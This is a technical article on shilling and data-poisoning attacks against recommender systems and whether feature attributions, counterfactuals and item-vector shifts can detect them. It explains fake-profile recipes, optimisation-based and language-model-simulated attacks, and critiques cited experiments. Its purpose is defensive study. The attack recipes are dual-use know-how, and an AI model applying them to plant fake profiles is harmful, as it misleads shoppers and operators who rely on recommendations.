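# Explanation methods for detecting data poisoning and shilling attacks in recommender systems

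## How fake profiles change recommendations, and what an explanation could show

A recommender system is software that predicts what a person will like from what many people have rated, bought or clicked. Shops, streaming services and news sites use such systems to pick the few items, out of thousands, that each visitor sees. The systems learn from whatever the public enters, so anyone who can open accounts can influence them. Data poisoning means changing a model's training data to change what the model does. A shilling attack poisons a recommender's training data with fake user profiles or ratings, usually to make one product appear more often or a rival's product less often.

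*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004), an early experimental study of shilling, already cited abuse at Amazon and eBay. It also cited Sony Pictures, which admitted in 2001 that it had promoted films with quotes from invented critics. Lam and Riedl searched MovieLens, the film recommender their own group ran, for signs that people were shilling new releases and found none. Nobody has a good figure for how common these attacks are on working sites, and much of the evidence comes from researchers who plant the fake profiles themselves.

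Researchers developed explanation methods separately from work on attacks, to show users and engineers why a model gave a particular output. An explanation might show which inputs mattered, which past ratings the model learned from, or what would have had to be different to change the output. These methods could also help detect attacks. If a handful of fake accounts put a book at the top of someone's list, a correct explanation of why the book is there should lead back to those accounts.

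### How a recommender turns ratings into predictions

Most shilling research concerns collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from the ratings of other people and needs no information about the items themselves. The oldest version looks for neighbours. It measures how closely each other user's ratings correlate with those of user $u$, keeps the $k$ closest, and predicts

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

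where $\bar r_u$ is the user's own average rating, $r_{v,i}$ is neighbour $v$'s rating of item $i$, and $w_{u,v}$ is the correlation between the two users. The weak point is the choice of neighbours. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, illustrates it with a reader called Alice, seven other genuine users and an author called Eve, in a simplified system that copies the rating of the single nearest neighbour. Alice's nearest genuine neighbour correlates with her at 0.94 and gave Eve's book a 2, so the system predicts that Alice will dislike it. Eve then adds three fake profiles. One of them correlates with Alice at 1.00 and gives the book a 5, and the prediction jumps from 2 to 5.

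Item-based collaborative filtering compares items instead of people. It predicts Alice's rating of a book from her own ratings of the books with the most similar rating patterns. Eve cannot edit Alice's ratings, so she can only make her book's rating pattern look more like those of the books Alice already likes. This is harder to do by accident and, as the experiments below confirm, harder to do with crude fake profiles.

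Matrix factorisation replaces neighbours with learned numbers. The model gives every user $u$ a latent vector $p_u$ and every item $i$ a latent vector $q_i$ (also called embeddings), each a short list of numbers, and predicts the rating by multiplying the two:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = p_u \cdot q_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{u,k}\,q_{i,k}$$

Training adjusts all the vectors until the products come close to the ratings people gave, usually with a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Suppose Alice's vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the book's is (2.0, 1.0). The prediction is 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Now Eve adds profiles that rate ordinary books much as Alice does and rate Eve's book 5. Training places the fake users' vectors near Alice's because their ratings are similar, and it adjusts the book's vector so that its product with each of theirs is near 5. If the book's vector moves to (3.0, 1.5), Alice's prediction rises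 to 3.75, even though her vector and ratings haven't changed.

Some newer recommenders, such as neural collaborative filtering, combine matrix factorisation with a neural network, so the prediction need not be a plain product of user and item vectors. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026) use neural collaborative filtering as one of three test models in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*. Graph recommenders treat users and items as nodes and interactions as links between them. In *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe attacks that exploit the way signals spread along those links.

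### What a fake profile contains

In a push attack, fake profiles give the target item the highest possible rating to get it recommended more, while in a nuke attack they give it the lowest to get it recommended less. Fake profiles also rate filler items to look like real users and, more importantly, to resemble the users the attacker wants to reach. In some attacks, they also rate a group of selected items, which the attacker picks by hand for a purpose. The injection rate is the share of all user profiles that are fake.

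Four patterns recur throughout the literature, and they differ mainly in what the attacker has to know.

| Attack | Filler items | Selected items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ratings scattered around the average of the whole data set | none | one overall average |
| Average | ratings scattered around each item's own average | none | the average of every item rated |
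| Bandwagon | random or average ratings | very popular items, rated at the maximum | which items are best-sellers |
| Segment | often the lowest rating | items that one group of users likes, rated at the maximum | that group's favourites |

Attack definitions vary between papers. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) defines the bandwagon attack as filling the profile with random ratings around the overall average. *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* (2019) uses filler ratings near each item's own average, and *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) allows either. Two papers that report detecting "bandwagon attacks" may therefore have tested somewhat different profiles.

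Lam and Riedl tested the random and average patterns on 7,463 MovieLens users and about a million ratings. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users and measured how often 22 target films appeared in users' top 40 recommendations. The random attack drew its ratings from a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1. Adding 100 average-attack profiles, an injection rate of about 1.3%, produced a nineteen-fold increase in the targets' appearances under the neighbour-based method that compares users. The same attack only roughly doubled their appearances under item-based filtering, where they had appeared less often to begin with.

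In that experiment, the recommender's mean absolute error, the usual measure of its accuracy, never rose by more than 0.023 on a five-point scale, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would have seen very little. Lam and Riedl thought the evidence was too mixed to conclude that such a measure could never reveal an attack. In the user-based system, films with few ratings were by far the easiest to push. New products have few ratings and are the ones a seller most wants to promote.

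The fake users in those experiments rated every film in the catalogue, which no real person does, and Lam and Riedl pointed out that an operator could detect them from that alone. Later attacks take less effort. Mobasher and colleagues distinguish the knowledge an attacker needs from the effort of entering the ratings, and report that the average attack can work just as well against user-based systems with filler ratings on only a small subset of items. Their segment attack also succeeded against item-based filtering, despite that method's robustness. For example, a children's fantasy author would create profiles that give the highest rating to her own book and the Harry Potter series, and the lowest to everything else, so that an algorithm that compares items treats her book as similar to Harry Potter. She needs no statistics from the site, and her book is recommended to the readers most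 likely to buy it.

All four patterns are fixed recipes, and once a defender knows the recipe the profiles are fairly easy to recognise. Attackers in more recent research therefore compute their profiles. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write the task as one optimisation inside another:

$$D_M = \arg\max_{D_M} L_{\text{attack}}(D, D_M, \Theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L_{\text{rec}}(D, D_M)$$

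Here $D$ is the genuine data, $D_M$ the fake data and $\Theta$ the recommender's parameters, including its latent vectors. The inner problem is to train the recommender on both genuine and fake data. The outer problem is to adjust the fake data so that the trained recommender does what the attacker wants. An attacker who cannot see the real system runs this procedure on a substitute model and hopes that the fake data will also work on the real one. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) uses a learned model to produce the profiles. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a language model to simulate the fake users, who can post reviews as well as ratings.

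Williams argued in 2006 that defenders could concentrate on the known attack recipes. Those recipes work because researchers derived them from the recommendation algorithms, so an attacker who departs from them will lose effect and need more profiles, which are easier to spot. This argument was reasonable when people designed profiles by hand, but it is much weaker against optimisation, which searches directly for profiles that depart from the recipes and still work.

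### Four kinds of explanation, on one small example

If a book has 20 honest ratings that average 3, five fake ratings of 5 raise its mean to (20 × 3 + 5 × 5) / 25 = 3.4. Five accounts would be a tiny injection rate on any large site, but they supply a fifth of this book's ratings. If the book had 2,000 honest ratings with the same average, the same five fake ratings would raise its mean by about 0.005.

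Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The best-known version is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. For input $j$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ inputs,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

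where $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has the real values of the inputs in $S$ and neutral baseline values for the rest. The bracket is the change that $j$ makes when it joins $S$, and the fraction averages that change over every order in which the inputs could join. The scores add up to the gap between the actual prediction and the baseline prediction. With 20 inputs there are already more than a million subsets, so practical tools sample them or approximate the sum.

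Suppose a simple model predicts Alice's rating as half her usual rating plus half the book's mean, with a baseline of 3 for both. Her usual rating is 4. Before the attack, the prediction is 3.5, and the Shapley values are 0.5 for Alice's habits and 0 for the book's mean. The attack raises the book's mean to 3.4, so the prediction becomes 3.7 and the values become 0.5 and 0.2. That change of 0.2 is an attribution shift, a change in feature attributions between two versions of a model or two periods. An operator can see from it that the book's mean now raises Alice's prediction. But five genuine readers who loved the book would have caused the same shift, and the Shapley values don't identify any accounts to investigate.

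The choice of inputs can hide the attack even more thoroughly. Barkan and colleagues, like many who work on explaining recommendations, score the items in the user's own history, so an explanation might attribute a recommendation of *The Lion King* to other films the viewer watched. Fake ratings are in other people's histories, so even an accurate attribution over Alice's past reading cannot list Eve's accounts. Under matrix factorisation, those ratings affect Alice's recommendations only through the book's latent vector.

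Training-data attribution measures how much each training example contributed to the output. The simplest method removes one example, retrains the model and compares the results. In the running example, removing one fake 5 lowers the mean from 3.4 to 3.33, while removing an honest 3 raises it to 3.42. The fake ratings therefore stand out from typical ones, and this kind of explanation has the great advantage of identifying particular ratings by particular users. But if one of the 20 honest readers also gave a 5, removing that rating would lower the mean by exactly as much as removing a fake one, because the method measures a rating's influence and not its sincerity. Scores for individual ratings can also understate the effect of a coordinated group. Removing each of the five fake ratings separately gives drops that add up to 0.33, but removing all five together lowers the mean by 0.4.

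A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to the data that would have changed the recommendation. Suppose the site shows only books with a mean rating of at least 3.2. Removing two ratings of 5 leaves the book's mean at 3.26, so the site still shows it, but removing a third lowers the mean to 3.18 and the site drops it. Any three ratings of 5 are therefore a complete counterfactual explanation, even though Eve planted five, and the three could include honest 5s if there are any. An investigator who deleted only those three would leave at least two of the fakes in the data.

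Written reasons, such as "recommended because readers rate it highly", are the easiest explanations for a customer to use and the hardest to check. That example accurately describes the poisoned data. Others may be unrelated to the recommender's computation if a template or a language model wrote them from the book's description.

Any kind of explanation can, to some degree, be plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation reflects what produced the output. Barkan and colleagues test faithfulness by deleting the items that an explanation scores highest and running the recommender again. If the recommended film's score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the ratio of the new score to the old is 0.25. Lower ratios mean that the explanation picked out items the model relied on. Barkan and colleagues criticize research on explainable recommendation for mostly measuring whether users find explanations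 clear or persuasive. Persuasiveness is of little use for finding an attack. Faithfulness is necessary but may not be enough, because a faithful explanation of the poisoned model in the running example would correctly show that the book's ratings are good.

The discussion so far concerns explaining the recommender in order to find an attack. A great deal of published work under a similar name instead explains a detector, a separate model that outputs a verdict such as "this user is fake", often based on statistical oddities in profiles. Explaining that verdict may show that the profile rated forty items in an hour, or that its ratings are suspiciously close to each item's average. This can help a moderator decide whether to close an account, but it can't reveal an attack the detector missed, because there is no verdict to explain. Good results in explaining detectors are therefore not evidence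 that explanations of recommendations reveal poisoning.

Explanations are available to attackers too, and Wang, Gao and colleagues describe one attack, H-CARS, that uses counterfactual explanations to build its fake profiles.

### What counts as finding an attack

A defender can flag a single rating (one of the 5s in the running example), a whole profile (one of Eve's accounts), a group of profiles that act together (all five accounts), or the target item (the book). The remedy depends on which of these the defender flags. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) observe in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that an operator who detects suspicious behaviour can delete the profiles responsible. An operator who only notices biased output may be unable to tell bogus profiles from genuine ones, and may have to correct for the bias without removing anyone. An attribution shift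 on the book's mean leaves the operator in the second position, because it identifies the book but not the accounts.

Researchers also measure how well the attack worked and how well the defender did. For the attack, prediction shift is the average change in the target item's predicted rating, and hit ratio is how often the item appears in users' top $N$ recommendations. A large prediction shift may barely change the hit ratio, since an item whose predicted rating rises from 2 to 3 will rarely reach a user's top $N$. For the defender, the detection rate is the share of fake profiles or ratings that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine ones flagged by mistake.

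How often a detector's flags are correct depends on the injection rate (the share of users who are fake) as well as on its detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a site has 10,000 users, 1% of them fake. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 90 of the 100 fake profiles and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. If 10% of the users were fake, about two-thirds of the original detector's flags would be correct. An experiment with a high injection rate can therefore make a method look far more usable than it would be on a site where attacks are rare.

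False alarms also probably affect the users with the most unusual tastes. Williams notes that collaborative filtering is good at serving such users because it finds others who share their tastes, but that it is hard to be certain whether an odd profile belongs to an attacker or an eccentric. Deleting all 585 flagged accounts would remove one genuine user in twenty.

Explanations might help here as a second check. If a reviewer read an explanation for each of the 585 flags, and used it to keep the flags on 90% of the fakes and clear 90% of the genuine users, about 81 fakes and 50 genuine users would remain flagged, and 62% of the flags would be correct. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. If the explanation only restates the features the detector used, genuine users with unusual profiles who looked fake the first time will look fake again, and the improvement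 will be much smaller.

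## Feature attributions before and after poisoning: the Amazon Electronics experiment

The book example used a made-up formula with two inputs to show a shift in feature attributions. In *Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability in E-Commerce Recommender Systems*, Alohali (2026) looked for a similar shift in a neural recommender trained on Amazon Electronics reviews. Alohali added fake profiles to the training data, retrained the model and compared the feature attributions for a recommendation before and after. The attributions changed visibly, but the experiment lacks the controls needed to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of retraining.

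### How SHAP and LIME produce their scores

SHAP, the tool Alohali used on the neural model, estimates Shapley values by sampling subsets of the inputs or by using model-specific shortcuts. For each subset, it keeps the real values of those inputs, fills in the others from background data, runs the model and averages the output.

A recommender may have only two inputs, the identity of the user and the identity of the item. There is no neutral "no item" to use as a baseline, so the program can fill in other items instead. The Shapley formula then reduces to

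$$\phi_{\text{item}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(i)-v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(u,i)-v(u)\bigr]$$

where $v(u,i)$ is the prediction for this user and item, $v(u)$ is the user's average prediction over all items, $v(i)$ is the item's average prediction over all users, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the average over everything. A push attack that raises the target's predictions for most users makes both brackets larger. A successful push should therefore raise the target's item attribution almost by definition.

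Alohali used LIME on a text-based model. To explain the score that a model gave to a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The words with the largest coefficients are the explanation. Since the deletions are random, two runs on the same text can produce different explanations.

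### Twenty fake profiles among 9,716 users

Alohali used Amazon's 2018 electronics reviews, keeping products with at least 25 reviews and users with at least 10. The poisoning experiment involved two models, SVD and NeuMF. SVD is a form of matrix factorisation, while NeuMF is a neural collaborative filtering model that runs a matrix-factorisation branch alongside a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Before the attack, NeuMF ranked the held-out test item in the top ten 23.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% for SVD.

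The attack used 20 fake users, who each gave the target item 5 stars and 49 popular products 1 star. This is nearly the reverse of a bandwagon attack, in which fake users praise best-sellers. Few genuine shoppers give the lowest rating to 49 popular products, so a simple check of user profiles would probably catch these accounts without explanations.

The injection rate was about 0.2%, which Alohali presents as a realistic effort for one person. As in the book example, the fake users could still supply a large share of the target's ratings. If the target had only the minimum of 25 genuine reviews, the fake users would supply 20 of its 45 ratings.

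Alohali measured the effect on 1,000 neutral users. SVD predicted a rating of at least 4 for the target for 544 of them before poisoning and 801 after, an increase of 47%. NeuMF placed the target in the top ten for 7 users before poisoning and 17 after. Alohali reports this as a 143% increase, but it amounts to ten more users. If each of those 24 appearances had been equally likely to come from the clean or the poisoned model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Neural networks also vary from one training run to the next, which makes the NeuMF result even less certain.

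Alohali then applied SHAP to one affected recommendation. The input item_id_mlp had little influence in the clean model but the most influence in the poisoned one. Its name suggests that it is the item's embedding in the MLP branch. Alohali concludes that the attack made the model rely on a memorised rule about a single feature instead of general patterns.

This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. One recommendation can't show how a whole model makes decisions, and Alohali judged the change by eye from a chart, without measuring its size. The chart's caption also reports a different result from the text, that brand and design gained influence and price lost it. But the NeuMF model Alohali describes takes none of these as inputs, and SHAP can only score a model's inputs, so the caption and the text don't seem to describe the same analysis.

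The lack of a control is a bigger problem. Alohali reports no false-alarm rate and no comparison with a second model trained on clean data. In the standard NeuMF design, both branches receive the item's identity and learn separate embeddings for it. Two training runs may produce models that make similar predictions but differ in how much they rely on the MLP branch and the matrix-factorisation branch. Retraining alone could therefore have caused the rise of item_id_mlp. Retraining the model several times on the original data would have shown how often that happens, and SHAP scores for products that were not attacked would have shown whether the change was specific to the target.

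Alohali also argues that SVD fails without warning because its latent factors give an investigator nothing to inspect, whereas a collapsing explanation in the other models could serve as an indirect warning. But SHAP only needs to run a model on chosen inputs, so it could also divide an SVD prediction between the user and the item. SVD would have been the better test because the attack changed its output for 257 more users rather than 10.

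### The text attack is separate evidence

The explanation similarity of 24% in Alohali's introduction comes from a different experiment. That experiment tested TF-IDF, a content-based recommender that matches the words in a user's past reviews with the words about a product, giving rare words more weight. Alohali replaced words with synonyms, without adding fake profiles, and counted an attack as successful if the match between user and item fell below 0.12.

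Alohali compared LIME's top keywords before and after each successful attack using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words the two lists share divided by the number of different words across both.

| Text attack | Success rate | Keyword similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen synonyms, full user profile | 76% | 0.241 |
| Chosen synonyms, minimal user profile | 64% | 0.258 |
| Random synonyms, minimal user profile | 52% | 0.279 |

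If each list has ten keywords, a similarity of 0.25 means that four remained after the attack, although Alohali describes the low similarity as a complete replacement. Some loss is also unavoidable when the attack replaces words and the explanation is made of them. Random synonyms reduced the similarity almost as much as carefully chosen ones, so a low score is little help in telling whether anyone intended an attack.

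For comparison, Alohali cites a similarity of 0.85 to 0.92 on unaltered text, but that range comes from earlier research on LIME, not from this model and these reviews. Alohali acknowledges that part of the drop may be LIME's ordinary variation. Running LIME twice on the unaltered reviews would have measured that variation.

Alohali calls the joint failure of recommendations and explanations a "dual failure cascade" and claims that explanations are more likely to fail when the recommendation has failed too. If this were true, it would help defenders, because successful attacks would be easier to detect from the explanations. But the keyword comparison covers only successful attacks. To support the claim, Alohali would also need to show that explanations failed less often when attacks were unsuccessful.

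### From a shift to a detector

Alohali suggests that companies track explanation drift and treat a sudden change as an early warning, but did not build or test such a monitor. Work on model monitoring supplies most of the procedure. The Explanation Shift Detector, introduced by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, tests whether a model is using new data differently from old data. Mougan and colleagues set out the steps in the paper's 2023 preprint:

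1. Train a model and compute Shapley values for held-out examples from the original data.
2. Compute Shapley values for the new data with the same model.
3. Label each list of Shapley values "old" or "new", and train a simple classifier to tell them apart.
4. Measure the classifier on examples it hasn't seen. An AUC near 0.5 means that it does no better than guessing, so there is no sign of a shift. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random new example above a random old one.)

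The classifier's coefficients then show which inputs account for the difference. Mougan and colleagues released the method as a software package, skshift.

Attributions can reveal changes that simpler checks miss. In one test, Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 examples with two independent inputs and another 50,000 in which the inputs had a correlation of 0.2. Each input's individual distribution was the same in both sets, and standard tests found no difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. A change in an input that the model ignored did not affect the attributions.

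Because Shapley values add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, two examples with different predictions must also have different attributions. But examples with the same prediction can have different attributions too. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates this with a model that adds two inputs, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. Swapping the ranges changes the attributions to both inputs but not the distribution of predictions, so an operator who watched only the predictions would miss the swap.

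The Explanation Shift Detector would need an important change to become a shilling detector, because it keeps the model fixed and compares two sets of data, while poisoning changes the model. If the inputs are only user and item identities, running the old model again on the same pairs gives the same attributions, however many fake profiles have arrived since. The published procedure would work better for a recommender that takes an item's mean rating as an input, because fake ratings change that number directly. Mougan and colleagues also say that their method can't detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, because the new data has no outcomes.

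Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, make the other half of the comparison. They keep the examples fixed and subtract the attributions of one model version from those of the next:

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \phi_B(x) - \phi_A(x)$$

The experiment measures the total change in attributions after poisoning, how many of the ten most important inputs stay the same, and how far the inputs' shares of importance shift. It also checks whether the changes in attribution add up to the change in the model's output. If they don't, the attribution method may be missing interactions between inputs.

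Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 pairs of models on three small standard datasets about breast cancer, wine and handwritten digits. Some pairs were controls that differed only in trivial settings. In five of these controls, the ten most important inputs were identical and the attributions accounted exactly for the change in output. Deeper decision trees on the breast cancer data redistributed importance the most. None of the models was a recommender, and the pairs differed in settings rather than training data. They also fixed the random seed, so their controls don't measure how much attributions vary between ordinary retrainings.

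A test for poisoning could combine the two methods. The operator would choose a fixed sample $U$ of established users, compute attributions under the old model $A$ and the new model $B$, and give each item a score for how far its attribution has moved:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\bigl[\phi_{B,\text{item}}(u,i)-\phi_{A,\text{item}}(u,i)\bigr]$$

To set an alarm threshold, the operator would compute the same scores between models trained only on clean data. A threshold above 99% of those scores gives a false-alarm rate of 1% for items. On a site with 10,000 products, this would flag about 100 honest products at every retraining, and perhaps one attack target. Reducing the false alarms to about one would require a threshold that only one clean score in 10,000 exceeds.

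The choice of clean retrainings also affects the result. Retraining on identical data with different random seeds measures only the variation from training itself, while retraining on successive months of honest data also captures changes in fashion and new releases. A threshold based on seeds alone would flag every new best-seller, but adjusting it to allow for best-sellers would let through any attack that looks like one. The operator also needs a period known to be free of attacks, because fake profiles already in the old data contribute to both models and may produce no shift.

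### An attack and an honest surge with the same attributions

Suppose a recommender's average predicted rating over all users and products is 3.5. The average is 3.9 for one user and 3.3 for one pair of headphones, and the prediction for that user and those headphones is 3.7. The formula for two inputs gives an attribution of 0.4 to the user and -0.2 to the headphones.

After an attack and retraining, the overall average is still 3.5. The shopper's average has fallen to 3.8, the headphones' average has risen to 4.4, and the prediction is now 4.7. The attributions are 0.3 for the user and 0.9 for the item.

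| | User | Item | Item's share of absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | -0.2 | 0.2 / 0.6 = 33% |
| After | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 1.2 = 75% |
| Change | -0.1 | 1.1 | 42 percentage points |

The two changes add up to 1.0, which is the rise in the prediction. Hemmat and Fatemi compare shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and, with natural logarithms, reaches 0.69 when they don't overlap. Here it is about 0.09. If retraining on clean data usually changed an item's attribution by 0.1, a rise of 1.1 would be very hard to explain by chance.

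Shares discard the sign of an attribution, which makes them less useful for detecting attacks. If the item's attribution had gone from -0.2 to 0.2 while the user's stayed at 0.4, the prediction would have risen by 0.4 but the item's share would have stayed at 33%. A detector should therefore check the signed attribution for increases to find push attacks and for decreases to find nuke attacks.

Now suppose a magazine praises the headphones and hundreds of genuine buyers give them 5 stars. The model could produce the same four averages, and SHAP would then return the same attributions. As in the book example, the attributions can't distinguish the two causes, and more accurate Shapley values wouldn't help, because the model's inputs contain nothing about the accounts and so can't show whether the buyers exist.

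In this example, the item's attribution also equals its average prediction minus the overall average (3.3 - 3.5 before the attack and 4.4 - 3.5 after it). The operator could have found the same change with much less computation by tracking each product's average predicted rating. Attributions are more likely to be worth computing in a recommender with many inputs, where they could show that a rise in a product's predicted rating came from its recent ratings and not from, say, its price.

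### False alarms in Meta's advertising models

Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about false alarms in *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*. They monitored attribution shifts in Meta's advertising models to detect broken data pipelines, not attacks. These models learn continuously from users' clicks, so one faulty input can affect which advertisements appear and therefore the data for the next round of training.

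Meta's engineers start from a known gap between the clicks the model predicted and the clicks that occurred. They take up to 10,000 examples from the affected period and the same number from before it, replace each input in turn with a fixed default value, and record how much the prediction changes. They then rank the inputs by how much their importance shifted between the two periods and pass the top 30 to an expert.

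In 11 test cases, the attribution method found 15 of 22 corrupted inputs (68%). It found at least one in every case, which is often enough to locate a shared cause. A method that needs less computation, based on changes in each input's correlation with the prediction, found 7 of 20 (35%) in the ten cases where it could be used.

The engineers then ran the calculation continuously to detect unnoticed problems. Its precision was low because they had difficulty distinguishing corrupted inputs from changes in users' behaviour or in the relationship between inputs and clicks. They kept the system mainly to speed up investigations after another signal had revealed a problem. In those investigations, comparing a period with the same hour on the previous day worked better than using the previous hour, since some inputs follow a daily cycle.

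A shilling attack is probably harder to catch this way than a pipeline fault. Lam and Riedl found that an effective attack barely changed a recommender's overall accuracy, so the operator may have no other signal to prompt an investigation. A pipeline fault can also have a very large effect on feature importance. In one of Meta's cases, the importance of a corrupted input rose from 0.0029 to 0.6282. A fake rating, by contrast, is a valid value in the normal range, and an attacker needs to promote or demote only one product.

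### Whether explanations react differently to attacks and to noise

The size of a shift in explanations would be informative, even without a perfect threshold, if ordinary disturbances changed explanations very little and attacks changed them a great deal. *Stability of Explainable Recommendation* (Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra, 2023) reports a relevant experiment that directly disturbed the parameters of trained recommenders, which requires access to the model, and used no fake profiles.

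The experiment used CER, A2CF and EFM, recommenders that justify a suggestion with product features taken from reviews, such as battery life. CER uses a neural network and gives a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change in a product's feature scores that would remove it from the user's top five recommendations. A2CF learns embeddings for users, items and features, and EFM is based on matrix factorisation. The data came from 2,832 Amazon Electronics users and 12,163 users of Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses.

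Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra added two kinds of noise, random and adversarial, to the model's parameters. Adversarial noise moves the parameters in the direction that most increases the model's training error. They scored each explanation by comparing its five features with those the user later praised in a real review. Their F1 score combines the share of the explanation's features that the user praised with the share of the praised features that the explanation included. The table gives the scores at the highest noise level for each dataset.

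| Model and data | No noise | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CER, Electronics | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| A2CF, Electronics | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| EFM, Electronics | 0.090 | 0.028 | not tested |
| CER, Yelp | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| A2CF, Yelp | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| EFM, Yelp | 0.031 | 0.024 | not tested |

Adversarial noise reduced scores more than random noise in all four comparisons, so the size of a drop is some evidence of an attack. But no single threshold would work for every model. On the Electronics data, adversarial noise reduced CER's score by 46%, while random noise reduced EFM's by 68%, so an alarm calibrated on CER would have flagged random noise in EFM as an attack.

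A2CF's results on Yelp give some support to monitoring explanations separately from recommendations. Adversarial noise reduced its explanation score by about a quarter, while its ranking quality fell only from 0.645 to 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This conflicts with a strong version of Alohali's claim that explanations and recommendations fail together. However, the explanation scores are very low even without noise, and they measure agreement with what users wrote, not faithfulness to the model. Random noise is also a poor substitute for clean retraining, because retraining fits a new set of parameters to the data, while noise moves the model away from parameters that already fit.

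The same two researchers later tried to make explanations harder to disturb. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra (2024), in *Robust Explainable Recommendation*, train a model on the ordinary table of product features and on a deliberately distorted copy at the same time:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,L(X,Y) + \lambda\,L(X,Y+\Delta Y)$$

Here $X$ records which features each user mentions, $Y$ records how reviewers describe each product, $\Delta Y$ is the distortion and $\lambda$ is the weight on the distorted copy. On a dataset of CD reviews, an attack on the parameters reduced CER's explanation score from 0.187 to zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the score fell only from 0.185 to 0.149. On Yelp, the attack reduced the score from 0.056 to 0.032 with the same weight, and from 0.063 to 0.015 with ordinary training. A weight of 0.9 ruined the Yelp explanations even without an attack.

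This is a form of robust training and doesn't detect anything, but it could help or hurt a detector that relies on attribution shifts. If it made attributions vary less between clean retrainings, the operator could set a lower alarm threshold. If it made the model respond less to fake reviews, an attack would produce a smaller shift and might stay below the alarm threshold, though it would probably also do less harm. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra attacked only the model's parameters, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

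## Changes in user and item vectors: two detection methods

Feature attributions relate a recommender's inputs to its outputs. With matrix factorisation, an operator can also inspect the latent vectors that fake ratings change. Shams (2024), in the Trinity College Dublin thesis *Recommender Systems*, studied how user and item vectors respond to fake ratings and concluded that the change in the target item's vector contributes most to the change in its predicted rating. In the earlier example, the vector of Eve's book moved while Alice's vector stayed the same.

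Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, use this movement to check incoming ratings. They calculate where a block of new ratings would put an item's vector, and reject the block if the vector would move too far from a reference cluster of users. ConsisRec, a more recent method, measures how much each user's vector changes when it hides some of the links in a graph of users and items. It then gives less weight to users whose vectors change a lot.

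### How far new ratings move an item

Suppose the model keeps the users' vectors fixed and refits only one item's vector, $V$. It chooses $V$ so that its product with each earlier rater's vector comes close to the rating that person gave. If the columns of $U$ are the earlier raters' vectors, the list $r$ holds their ratings and $\lambda$ is the penalty that keeps the numbers small, the solution is

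$$V = A^{-1}Ur, \qquad A = UU^{\top} + \lambda I$$

Now a block of new ratings $y$ arrives from users whose vectors are the columns of $X$. The refitted vector $\tilde V$ has to satisfy $(A + XX^{\top})\tilde V = AV + Xy$. Subtracting $(A + XX^{\top})V$ from both sides and rearranging gives the update that Shams and Leith use:

$$\tilde V - V = A^{-1}X\,\bigl(I + X^{\top}A^{-1}X\bigr)^{-1}\bigl(y - X^{\top}V\bigr)$$

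The last factor, $y - X^{\top}V$, is the gap between the ratings the new users gave and the ratings the model predicted for them. If the gaps are all zero, the item's vector doesn't move, however many accounts took part. The factor $A^{-1}X$ is small when many earlier raters of the item had tastes like the new users'. The middle factor corrects for overlap among the new raters, so ten accounts with the same vector move the item less than ten times as far as one would.

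The book with 20 honest ratings is the simplest case. Give every user the one-number vector 1 and leave out the penalty, so that the book's vector is just its mean rating, 3. Then $A = 20$, each of the five fake ratings has a gap of 2, and the update becomes

$$\tilde V - V = \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{1 + 5/20} \times (5 \times 2) = 0.4$$

With 200 honest ratings, the same five accounts move the book by about 0.05.

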